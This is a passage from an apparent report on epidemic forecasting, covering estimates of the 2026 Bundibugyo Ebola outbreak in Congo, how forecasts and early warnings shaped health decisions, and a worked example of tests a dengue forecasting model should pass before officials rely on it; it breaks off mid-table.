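In the current epidemic, 49.5% of the people with confirmed infections had died by 2 December. The true fatality rate could be lower, because people who are very ill or have died are more likely to be tested than people with a mild fever. In Haut-Uélé province, 13 of the first 14 people with confirmed infections died. If the true fatality rate there were 33%, 13 deaths would imply about 39 cases, of which health workers had found 14.

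The same calculation for the whole country gives only a rough estimate of cases, because the result depends heavily on the assumed fatality rate. At a fatality rate of 33%, 6,209 deaths imply about 18,800 cases, 50% more than the confirmed total. At 50%, they imply about 12,400, slightly fewer than Congo has confirmed. Uncounted deaths would raise both case estimates.

### The estimates and the official counts

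Epiforecasts, a group that includes researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, combined more of the evidence by fitting one model to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in Congo and to exported cases and deaths in Uganda. The model estimated infections, the share reported, the fatality rate and the reproduction number together, and its results for 13 June appear in ECDC's review. Officials gave other estimates at press conferences. WHO's emergencies chief, Chikwe Ihekweazu, said in July that the epidemic was "at least two to four times" the number of cases found, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Cases in DRC May Be Four Times Official Tally, Says Who* (2026). In August, Africa CDC put the true total at 10,000 to 15,000, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026).

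| Date | Estimate by | Estimated true total | Official count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Imperial College London | about 400 to 800 | 336 suspected | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| 13 June | Epiforecasts | 2,321 to 8,011 | 782 confirmed | 3.0 to 10.2 |
| 14 July | WHO | about 4,100 to 8,300 | 2,073 confirmed | 2 to 4 |
| 20 August | Africa CDC | 10,000 to 15,000 | 5,105 confirmed | 2.0 to 2.9 |

The totals for May and July are the stated ratios multiplied by the official count.

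The official count in the table changes from suspected cases in May to confirmed cases in June, which makes detection seem to get much worse. Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) gives 336 suspected cases for 16 May, which fits the ratio of 1.2 to 2.4. Using the handful of confirmed cases at the time would have given a ratio of 50 or more. Congo's situation reports soon stopped including suspected cases, so nobody could continue the comparison with them.

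The ratio seems to fall from June to August, which would mean that health workers were finding a larger share of cases. That is plausible because testing expanded quickly, but the ranges overlap and the methods differ, so the fall may not be real. If detection did improve, the epidemic grew more slowly than the case counts suggest.

Africa CDC's estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 cases doesn't quite match its statement that health workers were finding 30% to 40% of cases, which would put the total at 12,800 to 17,000. The estimate came from modelling by Congo's national research institute with Imperial College London and other partners, so it isn't fully independent of Imperial's earlier work. Kyeng Mercy, an Africa CDC official, stressed at the briefing that the figures were uncertain.

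ECDC concluded in June that many combinations of assumptions could explain the available data. This is another case where the data cannot determine the size of the epidemic. Epiforecasts estimated a reproduction number between 1.29 and 3.06 and a fatality rate between 28% and 61%. An epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.29 is much easier to stop than one with a reproduction number of 3.06.

### The US CDC's scenarios

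On 5 June the US CDC published projections up to 22 August. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated the outbreak as a branching tree of infections starting with one person. To match the real outbreak, they kept 500 simulations in which the first death came no later than 24 April and deaths had reached an assumed number, 50 in the main version, by 24 May. They also used these simulations to estimate when the epidemic began.

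Mooring and colleagues then continued each simulation for 90 days with different shares of patients in isolation. When health workers isolated 20% of patients, 65% of the simulations had at least 20,000 cases by 22 August. That share fell to 17% when they isolated 50% of patients and 1% when they isolated 70%.

Congo had confirmed 5,514 cases by 22 August, about a quarter of the estimated 20,000. The estimate looks much too high, but several things make the comparison difficult.

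Nobody measured the share of patients who were isolated as the model defines it, which means entering care an average of two days after their first symptoms and infecting nobody from then on. If health workers found 30% to 40% of cases, they can't have isolated more than that, and many patients reached them late. The real share was therefore probably closer to 20% than to 50%, which makes the 20% scenario, the one with the alarming result, the most relevant.

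The model includes infections that health workers never find. Africa CDC estimated the true number of cases on 20 August at 10,000 to 15,000, two to three times the confirmed count. In the 20% scenario, one in five simulations ended with between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, so this estimate is not surprising enough to refute the model.

Mooring and colleagues used a median reproduction number of 2.51. They took it from published estimates for Ebola outbreaks in general, and matching the simulations to deaths in this epidemic barely changed it. ECDC considers 2.51 relatively high, because a study of the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak in Congo found 1.37 (95% interval 0.85 to 2.02).

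Over three months, reproduction numbers of 2.5 and 1.37 lead to very different outbreaks. If 20% of patients infect nobody, these numbers fall to 2.0 and about 1.1. Each round of Ebola infection takes about 15 days, so there are six rounds in 90 days. The sixth round is 2⁶ = 64 times as large as the initial group of cases at 2.0, but less than twice as large at 1.1.

The reported trend suggests that the model's growth was too fast. Between 14 July and 22 August, total confirmed cases doubled in about 28 days, compared with roughly 15 in the 20% scenario. Only a large fall in the share of cases detected could hide growth that fast, and the estimates from those months don't point to one. Families may also have changed their behaviour, for example by avoiding sick people. The model leaves this out, which Mooring and colleagues list as a limitation.

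The projection was more useful as a warning than as a numerical forecast. Mooring and colleagues wrote that if few patients were isolated, the outbreak could become the second largest in history within three months, and it did. They attributed this risk mainly to how large the outbreak already was when laboratories confirmed it.

### Projections that were too low

Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted curves to the total number of confirmed cases from 14 May to 14 July 2026 and extended them for six months. They could obtain only 53 of the 61 situation reports from that period, and they used 21 of those 53 to fit the curves.

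The logistic and Gompertz curves rise in an S-shape towards a ceiling, which the logistic curve approaches faster. The third projection is a straight line that adds 47.6 cases a day, the average for the first half of July. The confirmed totals in the last column come from *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, WHO and Global.health.

| Projection for | Logistic curve | Gompertz curve | Straight line | Confirmed cases |
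|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | 2,388 | 2,898 | 3,550 | 4,945 by 15 August |
| 14 October 2026 | 2,434 | 3,428 | 6,456 | 6,757 by 7 September |
| 14 January 2027 | 2,435 | 3,508 | 10,839 | 10,920 by 7 November |

The count passed the highest six-month projection in less than four months. The Gompertz curve, which fitted the early data best, gave a 95% range of 3,049 to 4,110 for January, but the confirmed total had exceeded that range by mid-August. The range accounted for random scatter around the curve, but not for the possibility that the epidemic wouldn't follow a Gompertz curve.

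The S-shaped curves did badly because a running total grows by a smaller percentage each day even when daily cases are steady. If 50 new cases arrive every day, a total of 1,000 grows by 5% a day and a total of 2,000 by 2.5%. An S-shaped curve fitted to that slowdown predicts that the total will level off. Daily cases from July to December were fairly steady, at roughly 60 to 90 on average. Steady counts could also partly reflect how many samples laboratories can test in a day, in which case they would be a poor measure of infections.

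Mwenebitu and colleagues had evidence of this problem before they published. They refitted the Gompertz curve to four shorter stretches of the data, and all four projections of the total for 14 July were too low, by 27% for the shortest series and 5.6% for the longest. When they fitted a more flexible curve without constraining its shape, it matched the data more closely and its ceiling rose above 24,000 cases. They concluded that the data could not determine the final size. They called the projections planning scenarios rather than reliable estimates, a qualification that few readers of a headline figure would see.

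### The projection of 1.4 million cases in 2014

The best-known Ebola projection is also from the US CDC. In September 2014, during the West African epidemic, its modellers calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing more was done to control the disease. They estimated that there were 2.5 times as many cases as were reported, which raised the projection to 1.4 million. They got the factor of 2.5 by comparing the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use on one day in August with the number actually in use.

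The whole West African epidemic ended with just over 28,000 reported cases, so the projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 20 times too high. The 1.4 million figure includes unreported cases, so comparing it with 28,000 would overstate the error as about 50 times.

The correction factor therefore explains little of the error. Even if every case had been reported, it would have made the projection only 2.5 times too high. Most of the error came from assuming that cases would keep doubling for four more months. The projection was conditional on nothing more being done, but governments and aid agencies built treatment centres, organised safe burials and isolated patients, and people changed how they cared for the sick. This is partly why the doubling stopped sooner.

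A single correction factor also assumes that health workers will miss the same share of cases throughout. The 2026 estimates that cases in August were two to three times the official count have the same limitation. Multiplying December's 12,550 confirmed cases by two to three would give 25,000 to 38,000 cases, but without evidence that the August ratio still held.

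## Studies of decisions made with predictions

A forecast's score measures how close it came to the count that followed. It does not measure whether anyone acted on the forecast or whether fewer people fell ill as a result. A forecast that arrives after a decision cannot affect that decision, however accurate it is. A rough forecast can help if it correctly shows which of two districts will need more hospital beds.

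### The probability at which a response pays

Under what forecasters call the cost-loss rule, a ministry should respond when the probability of an outbreak exceeds the cost of responding divided by the loss a response would prevent. If a response costs $20,000 and prevents a loss of $200,000, the threshold is 10%. At that probability, responding in 100 districts costs $2 million, and waiting leads to about ten outbreaks, which also cost $2 million.

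The rule works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated. The table gives the totals for 100 districts that all have the same forecast.

| Stated probability | Districts that would have outbreaks | Choice under the rule | Total cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | Respond | $2 million | $3 million |
| 15% | 5 | Respond | $2 million | $1 million |
| 5% | 15 | Wait | $3 million | $2 million |
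| 60% | 40 | Respond | $2 million | $8 million |

A ministry wastes $1 million if it responds to a forecast of 15% when the true figure is 5%, and loses the same amount if it waits because of a forecast of 5% when the true figure is 15%. The 60% forecast is also badly calibrated, but the error does no harm because the true figure, 40%, is still above the threshold. The error would do harm if the response cost $100,000, because the threshold would then be 50%.

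The same calculation includes false alarms. In the earlier example, where only 4% of a ministry's alarms were real, a full response to every alarm would cost $500,000 for each $200,000 saved, so the ministry should first check each alarm by phone.

The rule also requires an estimate of how much loss the response prevents, which has to come from studies of outcomes. If the response prevents only half of the $200,000 loss, the threshold rises to 20%.

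### Scoring a forecast by the allocation it leads to

Officials often must decide where to send a fixed supply of resources. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) propose judging a forecast by how well it would have guided that decision. If the forecast is right, the best allocation gives every place the same probability of running short.

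Suppose two towns' needs are forecast to follow exponential distributions with averages of 1 and 4 units. The best way to split 10 units between them is 2 and 8, which leaves each town a 13.5% chance of running short. If the towns turn out to need 1 and 10 units, the second is 2 units short. Even if the needs had been known in advance, there would have been a shortage of 1 unit, because the towns needed 11 in total. The allocation score counts only the avoidable shortage, so it is 1, where 0 is a perfect score.

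A forecast with averages of 1 and 4 for two places and a forecast with averages of 2 and 8 lead to the same split of resources, so they get the same allocation score. This score depends on how well a forecast predicts the relative needs of places, while the weighted interval score (WIS) is calculated for each place separately.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave of 2021/22. They assumed a hypothetical national supply of 15,000 units, with each admitted patient needing one. The table shows averages over 13 weeks, and lower is better on both scores.

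| Method | Allocation score | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Split by state population | 464 | none |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Baseline (latest count) | 594 | 93 |

Allocating by the hub ensemble's forecasts left 16% less avoidable shortage than allocating by population, which requires only a census. No individual model did better than allocating by population, not even JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, which had the best weighted interval score.

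The weighted interval score (WIS) and the allocation score ranked models most differently for the forecasts for 3 January 2022, near the peak. JHUAPL-Bucky had a better WIS than the CU-select model (102 against 133), but its allocation score was twice as bad (1,358 against 669). CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the differences between states better. Allocating resources based on JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

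This was a retrospective exercise with hypothetical supplies, and the teams had not known they would be scored this way. The method also leaves out vaccines and anything else that changes the course of the epidemic, and it ignores fairness.

Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection*, compared alarm rules on weekly malaria data from ten Ethiopian districts. They plotted the number of cases each rule might have prevented against the number of alerts it raised. A simple cutoff based on counts from the same week in past years did as well as more complex rules.

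### Dengue and malaria warnings in use

Replays have to assume that a response works. Evidence from real responses, such as those guided by the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue, is harder to interpret. A research programme based at WHO developed EWARS with health ministries and universities. The system uses past cases, weather and mosquito data to estimate the probability of an outbreak in each district, and raises an alarm when that probability crosses a threshold. Two alarms in a row should trigger an initial response, and three should trigger a stronger one.

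*Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* (Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues, 2021) examined the use of EWARS in 20 Mexican districts in 2017. Eleven districts had alarms, and outbreaks followed in two of them. The researchers compared how much mosquito control those two districts and the other nine had done, including larval control, in which workers treat or remove the water where mosquitoes breed.

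| Districts with alarms | Households reached by larval control before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nine without an outbreak | 4.93% | 4.48% |
| Two with an outbreak | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Benitez-Valladares and colleagues conclude that a timely response to the alarms prevented outbreaks. But the nine districts without outbreaks were already doing about 15 times as much larval control before the alarm as the two with outbreaks, and on average they did slightly less afterwards. Steady routine work, rather than EWARS, could explain the difference. So could differences in circulating dengue strains or past immunity, which the researchers could not take into account. The comparison is also weak because only two districts had outbreaks, both in the state of Nuevo León. The researchers state that they did not assess the system's effectiveness, which would need a randomised trial.

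Any of the nine alarms without outbreaks could have been false, or the response could have prevented the outbreak that would have confirmed it. The positive predictive value of the alarms was therefore somewhere between 18% and 100%.

Other evaluations asked users for their opinions. *Early warning and response system (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* reports that 34 health officers in 30 districts of Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico were generally satisfied with the system after seven to ten months. In *Evaluation of an operational malaria outbreak identification and response system*, researchers used questionnaires at clinics to assess a malaria alert system in South Africa's Mpumalanga province. Uganda's malaria alarm compares each week's cases with the previous five years, and *Uganda Public Health Fellowship Program’s Contributions to Malaria Control Programs 2015–2022* reports that it helped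 detect 14 outbreaks early. Without a comparison with similar districts that had no alarm, nobody can tell how much it reduced the size of those outbreaks.

The review *Early warning systems (EWSs) for chikungunya, dengue, malaria, yellow fever, and Zika* found that most evaluations used past data and that researchers had put little effort into testing whether the systems reduced outbreaks.

*The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* found that death rates from floods and storms fell by 73% between 2000–09 and 2014–23 in countries with health early-warning systems, and by 21% in countries without them. The countries with warnings may also have had better shelters and hospitals, so the gap can't be credited to the warnings alone.

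Randomised trials of dengue control are feasible. In Singapore, researchers randomly chose eight areas for releases of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that helps to suppress the mosquito population, and seven areas for comparison without releases. *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence* compares dengue rates among the roughly 724,000 residents of these areas. *Measuring the effectiveness of integrated vector management with targeted outdoor residual spraying* describes a Malaysian trial of preventive mosquito control in 300 clusters of housing. Neither trial tests a forecast, but the same design could be used to test one. A ministry that cannot introduce a warning system everywhere at once could choose the first districts at random and compare their dengue cases with those in districts still waiting for the system.

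### Acting early against cholera

After Hurricane Matthew struck Haiti on 4 October 2016, cholera cases rose quickly in the south-west. A team of modellers and aid workers began building a real-time forecast on 18 October. On 25 October the health ministry decided where to send a million doses of vaccine, based on hurricane damage, reported cases and expert opinion. The team's first report came out on 11 November, the day vaccination began (Pasetto, Finger and colleagues, 2018, *Near real-time forecasting for cholera decision making in Haiti after Hurricane Matthew*).

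The forecast put the two south-western departments at greatest risk, which matched the ministry's assessment. It estimated that vaccination would prevent between 943 and 1,830 cases by the end of the year, depending on rainfall. These figures assume that the vaccine was 87% effective and reached 90% of people in the target areas, and the real number of prevented cases is unknown. The forecast might not have improved the choice of areas, because it gave a low risk to some unvaccinated communes, such as Abricots and Tiburon, where cases later increased.

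Aid agencies have since tried to shorten the delay by agreeing on a trigger in advance, an approach they call anticipatory action. For cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the United Nations humanitarian office set the trigger for releasing response money at 15 cases a day. *A simulation-based policy analysis of anticipatory action for cholera outbreaks* (Loo, Rajah and colleagues, 2025) simulated a health zone of 540,000 people. In the simulation, the trigger started the response on 25 October 2022, seven weeks before the government declared an outbreak.

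| Response | Change in total infections after 3 months | After 6 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | −24% | −28% | −2% |
| Early action and earlier vaccination, one dose | −29% | −36% | +2% |
| Early action and earlier vaccination, two doses for half as many people | −26% | −17% | −9% |

Early action mostly postponed infections. The emergency measures ended in December, immunity from a single vaccine dose wore off after six months, and people the response had protected then caught cholera in a second wave. An evaluation that stopped at six months would have shown a large success.

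The simulation is not evidence that a trigger worked in a real outbreak. Its early-action scenarios also included targeted work around each patient's home, which the comparison scenario lacked, so the early start does not explain the whole difference between them. The model also failed to reproduce two sharp rises in the real infection data. A trigger based on reported cases depends on how completely a zone reports them. In a zone that reports a fifth of its cases, 15 reported cases a day means 75 actual cases.

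### How officials used forecasts

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries about the COVID-19 pandemic and interviewed 13. In Malawi, forecasts helped officials decide where to put treatment centres, and in Madagascar they guided the daily deployment of ambulances. Officials found forecasts most useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests. The cost-loss rule covers this kind of decision.

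The rule requires a probability, but many users did not look for one. In high-income countries, 18 of 25 respondents said that an explicit statement of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with three of 13 in low-income countries. Late data were another obstacle. One official in Madagascar thought that with timely data "there wouldn't have been forecasting problems". The researchers recruited respondents largely through professional networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people who work with modellers.

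For *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2025), Crouch, Allen and colleagues interviewed 23 staff of state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Some had found COVID-19 models too inaccurate to use, and small counties had too few cases for a reliable local forecast. Most departments relied on dashboards of simple case rates. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* reports that Sweden's public health agency chose to wait for more data before modelling COVID-19, partly because predictions from adapted influenza models did not match what had happened in Wuhan and Lombardy.

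Interviews provide little evidence about health outcomes. In *Development of a climate-sensitive disease forecasting tool in the Horn of Africa*, 32 of 63 informants said that actions on future disease risk had led to a positive outcome. Some meant fewer cases or deaths, but others meant a policy brief or better public education.

People must also be able to respond quickly to a warning. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment of 41 health emergencies in five countries, in which only 49% met the target of completing the first response within seven days of notification.

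### When resources follow the reported cases

Incomplete data can lead a health ministry to send help to the wrong place even when the forecast is accurate. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 cases. One reports 80% of them and the other 20%, so the ministry sees 800 and 200. If it divides 100 response teams in proportion, the first district gets 80 teams and the second gets 20.

The teams then find more cases in districts that have more teams. If reporting in the first district rises to 90% and the second stays at 20%, the next counts are 900 and 200, and the split becomes 82 to 18. A model trained on these counts would estimate 4.5 times as much disease in the first district, although each district has 1,000 cases. Its forecasts can still score very well because later reports match them.

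If each team can treat ten patients, the 100 teams treat 1,000 of the 2,000 patients however the ministry divides the teams between the two districts. The avoidable shortage is therefore zero, so the allocation score would not reflect that 80% of patients get treatment in one district and 20% in the other.

Dividing each district's count by the fraction of its cases that are reported restores the even split, and even a poor estimate of that fraction helps. If the ministry believes the second district reports 40% of its cases, it estimates 500 cases there and sends 33 teams instead of 20.

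Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, describes a well-known American case in which a commercial algorithm predicted patients' health risks using past spending on care as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Similarly, the district that reports 20% of its cases seems to need less because the health system has done less for it.

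*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 Greek entry points from August to November 2020. Greece had reopened its borders that summer and could test only about one in six arriving households. It avoided relying on reported cases, while other European countries judged travellers by their home countries' official case figures.

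Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and sex, and estimated each group's infection rate from its own recent test results. Each group got a risk score that rose with the estimated rate and with the uncertainty about it. Some tests therefore went to groups with little data. Without these tests, a group that seemed safe would have had no new tests, and a sudden rise in infections there would have gone unnoticed.

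The researchers reweighted Eva's results to estimate how many infected travellers other testing methods would have found. If Eva had a 40% chance of testing an infected traveller and random testing would have had a 20% chance, that traveller counts as half a case for random testing.

| Alternative method | Infections found by Eva for each one found by the alternative, August–September | October |
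|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Targeting by reported cases | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Targeting by reported deaths | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Targeting by share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Eva's advantage shrank in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31% of them. Models using official case, death and testing data from travellers' home countries were barely better than chance at identifying countries where more than 0.5% of travellers were infected. Reported cases also typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days.

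The Eva study is the strongest evidence in this section that acting on predictions made a difference, because Eva was used to make real decisions across a whole country. However, its effect was estimated without a randomised trial, and the study counted infections found at the border, not illness or deaths prevented in Greece.

A health ministry could copy Eva's method by reserving some of its teams for districts that report little, and using what they find to adjust where it sends teams next. Campbell recommends that agencies publish a model's accuracy separately for each population group and region, with a minimum standard for all. Checking an outbreak model's accuracy this way requires an independent measure of disease, such as a household survey.

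## Tests a model should pass before officials rely on it

Neither health ministries nor researchers have an agreed standard for how well a model must work when many clinics don't report, so a ministry has to set its own. Ministries' manuals cover how to count clinic reports, and researchers' checklists cover how to describe models.

### What the existing standards require

EPIFORGE, a checklist for papers on epidemic forecasting, comes closest to a test for forecasting models. It lists 19 things that a paper should report, including whether the researchers made the forecasts in real time, how they filled gaps in the data, which benchmark they used and what weaknesses the data have. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They invited 69 modellers and forecast users, of whom 46 took part. The panel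 kept the items it rated at least 8 out of 10 on average and settled the borderline ones at a meeting.

EPIFORGE is a voluntary reporting guideline, and Pollett and colleagues stress that it is not advice on how to forecast. It includes an item on time-stamping published forecasts, but none on the data vintage behind them or on reporting completeness. Disclosure also has limits. Aygün and colleagues disclosed that they had ignored differences between live and final data, but this did not prevent the leakage that Bracher and Funk found.

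*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in papers on clinical models, which estimate one patient's risk. Several would suit surveillance, including separate accuracy results for subgroups and an explanation of what users should do when the model's inputs are poor or unavailable. But "missing data" in this checklist means blanks in patients' records, whereas the main problem in surveillance is patients who have no record. Of the 200 people who answered the final survey on the checklist, one came from Africa. Collins and colleagues also say the checklist is not a tool for judging a model's quality.

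Researchers often leave out what these checklists ask for. The review by Geffroy and colleagues includes unvalidated models, for example, although many of the studies it covers are older than EPIFORGE. Forecast hubs probably do more to enforce good practice, because teams must submit time-stamped forecasts in a common format to take part.

WHO's principles for AI in health, as listed by Mitra and colleagues, are autonomy, safety, transparency, accountability, inclusivity and equity. *Evaluation of public health analytics*, WHO's report of an October 2024 workshop, acknowledges that the field "still lacks formal guidelines and principles of best practice". WHO's Berlin hub has since set a goal that by 2030 every country should detect and understand new threats within 24 hours, but its publications up to October 2026 include no standard for testing models. In *External facing*, an entry by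 Pujari (2026) in WHO's list of permitted AI uses allows real-time outbreak detection and forbids tracking individuals without their consent, but sets no level of accuracy.

*New guidance launched to help Europe detect respiratory virus threats earlier* (Winn, 2026) reports that ECDC published guidance on respiratory virus surveillance in July 2026. The guidance gives countries a common framework that they can adapt for their surveillance systems. *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response*, by Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues, including Africa CDC head Jean Kaseya, argues that Africa needs an ethical framework and guidelines for AI. In February 2026 Africa CDC still described its framework for governing health data as forthcoming.

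In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, ordered US federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before launch, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, and stop using any that do not comply.

The rule rarely applies to disease surveillance. Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists the healthcare uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosis and the allocation of care under public insurance, and surveillance is not among them. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out* reports that the health department, which includes the CDC, classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, neither of them at the CDC.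 Yet the CDC uses machine learning to look for outbreaks in emergency-department data. An agency can argue that a forecast is not a "principal basis" for any decision because its officials also consider other factors.

CDC's *AI Strategy* makes general commitments to validation and risk-based oversight but, like the two checklists, sets no requirement for reporting completeness. WHO's surveillance manuals define completeness, but as a measure of how well clinics report. Maroufi and colleagues come closer to connecting completeness with models. In their ratings of data sources, completeness has a weight of 0.15 for training a model and 0.10 for forecasting. But they define it as how full the records are and how easily they link to other datasets, and they rate the data, not any model.

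### Choosing the decision and replaying past seasons

Suppose a country has 200 districts with ten clinics each. In a typical week, 1,400 of the 2,000 clinics send in their dengue form, so reporting completeness is 70%. Developers offer the health ministry a machine-learning model that uses past counts, rainfall and temperature to forecast each district's reported cases and the probability of an outbreak. Any pass mark is a judgement, so the ministry should write down its pass marks before it sees the results.

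A test should start by naming one decision, the person who makes it and the day that person needs the forecast. A model fails if its forecasts could not change the decision or come too late. In this country, the head of mosquito control decides every Monday which districts get a team to clear breeding sites. The developers first offered forecasts one week ahead, but teams need two weeks to reach a district, so the model failed. It passed once the developers forecast three weeks ahead. The ministry also used the cost-loss rule to work out that sending a team is worth the cost when the probability of an outbreak is above 25%.

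A replay of past seasons can then show whether the model is ready for a live trial. For each past Monday, the developers must train and run the model on the data as they stood that day. If the first count includes 60% of a week's cases, a first count of 60 usually grows to 100. A model trained on corrected data and only scored on the original counts would treat the 60 as complete and underestimate that week's cases. The ministry also has to decide which later version of the data counts as the outcome, for example the figure 12 weeks afterwards.

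| Data in the replay | Model's weighted interval score (WIS) | Score of a seasonal average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, corrected data | 8.2 | 11.0 | 0.75 |
| Data vintages | 10.4 | 11.0 | 0.95 |

The model's lead over the seasonal average falls from 25% to about 5% when the test uses only the data available on each forecast date. Late reports barely affect the seasonal average because it uses only earlier years. The model would fail the test if its lead vanished, or if the developers could not reconstruct the data for each date.

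Researchers working on American data can get vintages, meaning the data as they stood on a chosen date, from public archives. Bracher and Funk point to the open repository of COVID-19 indicators run by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, which keeps successive versions of each figure. EpiBenchmark, a newer tool, fetches the vintages and saves fixed copies so that other researchers can repeat the scoring. In 2026 it was still at version 0.0.1.

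A ministry can build its own archive by saving a dated copy of its database every week. For 200 districts, a copy covering the latest 52 weeks has 10,400 rows, which fits on any laptop. Each row should include the number of cases, forms expected and forms received, because later tests depend on these counts. If nobody saved past copies, the replay is impossible in most databases, so the ministry should start saving now and go straight to a live trial. It should also go straight to a live trial if it is testing a language model that may have read about the past outbreaks in training.

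The replay should compare the model with more than one simple baseline. The dengue model scored 13% better than a baseline that repeats last week's count, which scored 12.0, but only 5% better than the seasonal average. The ministry had set a margin of 5%, the same as Xiang and Zhu used for nowcasting, so the model passes narrowly.

The model also has to beat the rule officials already use, which is to send a team when last week's cases are more than twice the usual number for the season. In the two replayed seasons, which had 200 outbreaks, the rule and the model each raised 400 alarms. The rule caught 80 outbreaks and the model caught 110, so 20% of the rule's alarms were real, compared with 27.5% of the model's. Only the model exceeded the 25% at which a response is worthwhile. If the two had tied, the ministry should have kept the rule, because any district officer can check it by hand.

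### A season of silent running

The model then runs every week for a whole season while officials work as before, without seeing its forecasts. The developers save each forecast, with a time stamp, somewhere they cannot alter it. This rules out leakage and shows practical matters that a replay does not, such as whether the weather data arrive on time and who runs the model when its usual operator is ill.

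Officials should not act on the forecasts during the test, because if their response prevents an outbreak, a correct alarm will look false. This problem made it impossible to judge the Mexican dengue alarms. The model fails if it misses more than one weekly forecast in ten or loses its lead over simple methods such as the seasonal average. The dengue model passed because it produced 28 forecasts in a 30-week season and kept a 6% lead over the seasonal average.

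One season of silent running may not be enough, because a quiet year shows little about how the model would perform in a bad one. If the season was quiet, the ministry should keep the model running silently for another.

A live season also provides forecasts for checking calibration when it matters most. The table groups the 5,600 forecasts (200 districts over 28 weeks) by how the epidemic then developed. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell within the 80% intervals.

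| Phase of the epidemic | Forecasts | Model's coverage | Seasonal average's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4,200 | 84% | 86% |
| Rising | 600 | 51% | 62% |
| Peak | 200 | 45% | 60% |
| Falling | 600 | 76% | 70% |
| All | 5,600 | 78% | 81% |

The model's intervals contained the outcome 78% of the time overall, which looks acceptable only because three-quarters of the forecasts were for flat periods. During rises, the outcome fell outside the interval about half the time, usually above it.

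But the pass mark for rising weeks should be lower than 80%. Choosing weeks because cases rose also selects the weeks that surprised forecasters, so even a well-calibrated model will do worse in them. A fairer mark is the coverage of a simple comparison model in the same weeks. The dengue model fails this test because its coverage is 11 percentage points lower during rises and 15 points lower at peaks. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging models on these weeks alone would favor a model that always predicted a surge, so the ministry also counts false alarms over the whole season.

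Even if the model fails this test, its alarms can still be worth following, because the ministry judged them separately by the outbreaks they caught. But the ministry should not tell hospitals that the top of the model's range is the most beds they will need. The developers could widen the intervals whenever recent counts are growing quickly, but they would have to test the change on another season, because they would have chosen it after seeing this one.

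### Districts with few reports

A model can perform well on the national average and still fail in the districts that report least. Campbell recommends a minimum standard for every region, which suggests splitting the results by how completely each district reports. In this example, the ministry tests predictions against the admission registers of district hospitals, which do not depend on the weekly forms. It cannot use reported cases, because a model can score well on them by predicting that clinics that don't report will continue not to report.

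| Average completeness | Districts | Model's WIS relative to seasonal average | Outbreaks in hospital registers | Outbreaks the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 0.93 | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| 70% | 70 | 0.96 | 35 | 20 (57%) |
| 38% | 50 | 0.92 | 25 | 5 (20%) |

The model scores best in the 50 districts that report least, yet it misses four out of five outbreaks there. If a model must catch at least 50% of outbreaks in every group of districts to pass, this one fails. Chance is unlikely to explain the failure, because the model caught five of 25 outbreaks in those districts, and the 95% interval for that rate, about 9% to 39%, is entirely below the pass mark. The true rate may be lower, because people in remote districts may not reach a hospital.

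Reporting can also collapse in a district that normally reports well. To prepare for this, the ministry takes the 80 districts with good data, removes some of their forms and reruns the whole analysis, including the nowcast and any gap-filling. An outbreak test has to include clinics too busy with dengue patients to fill in forms, a case that Feng and colleagues' deletions left out.

| Forms withheld | Outbreaks flagged, out of 40 | Typical width of the 80% interval |
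|---|---|---|
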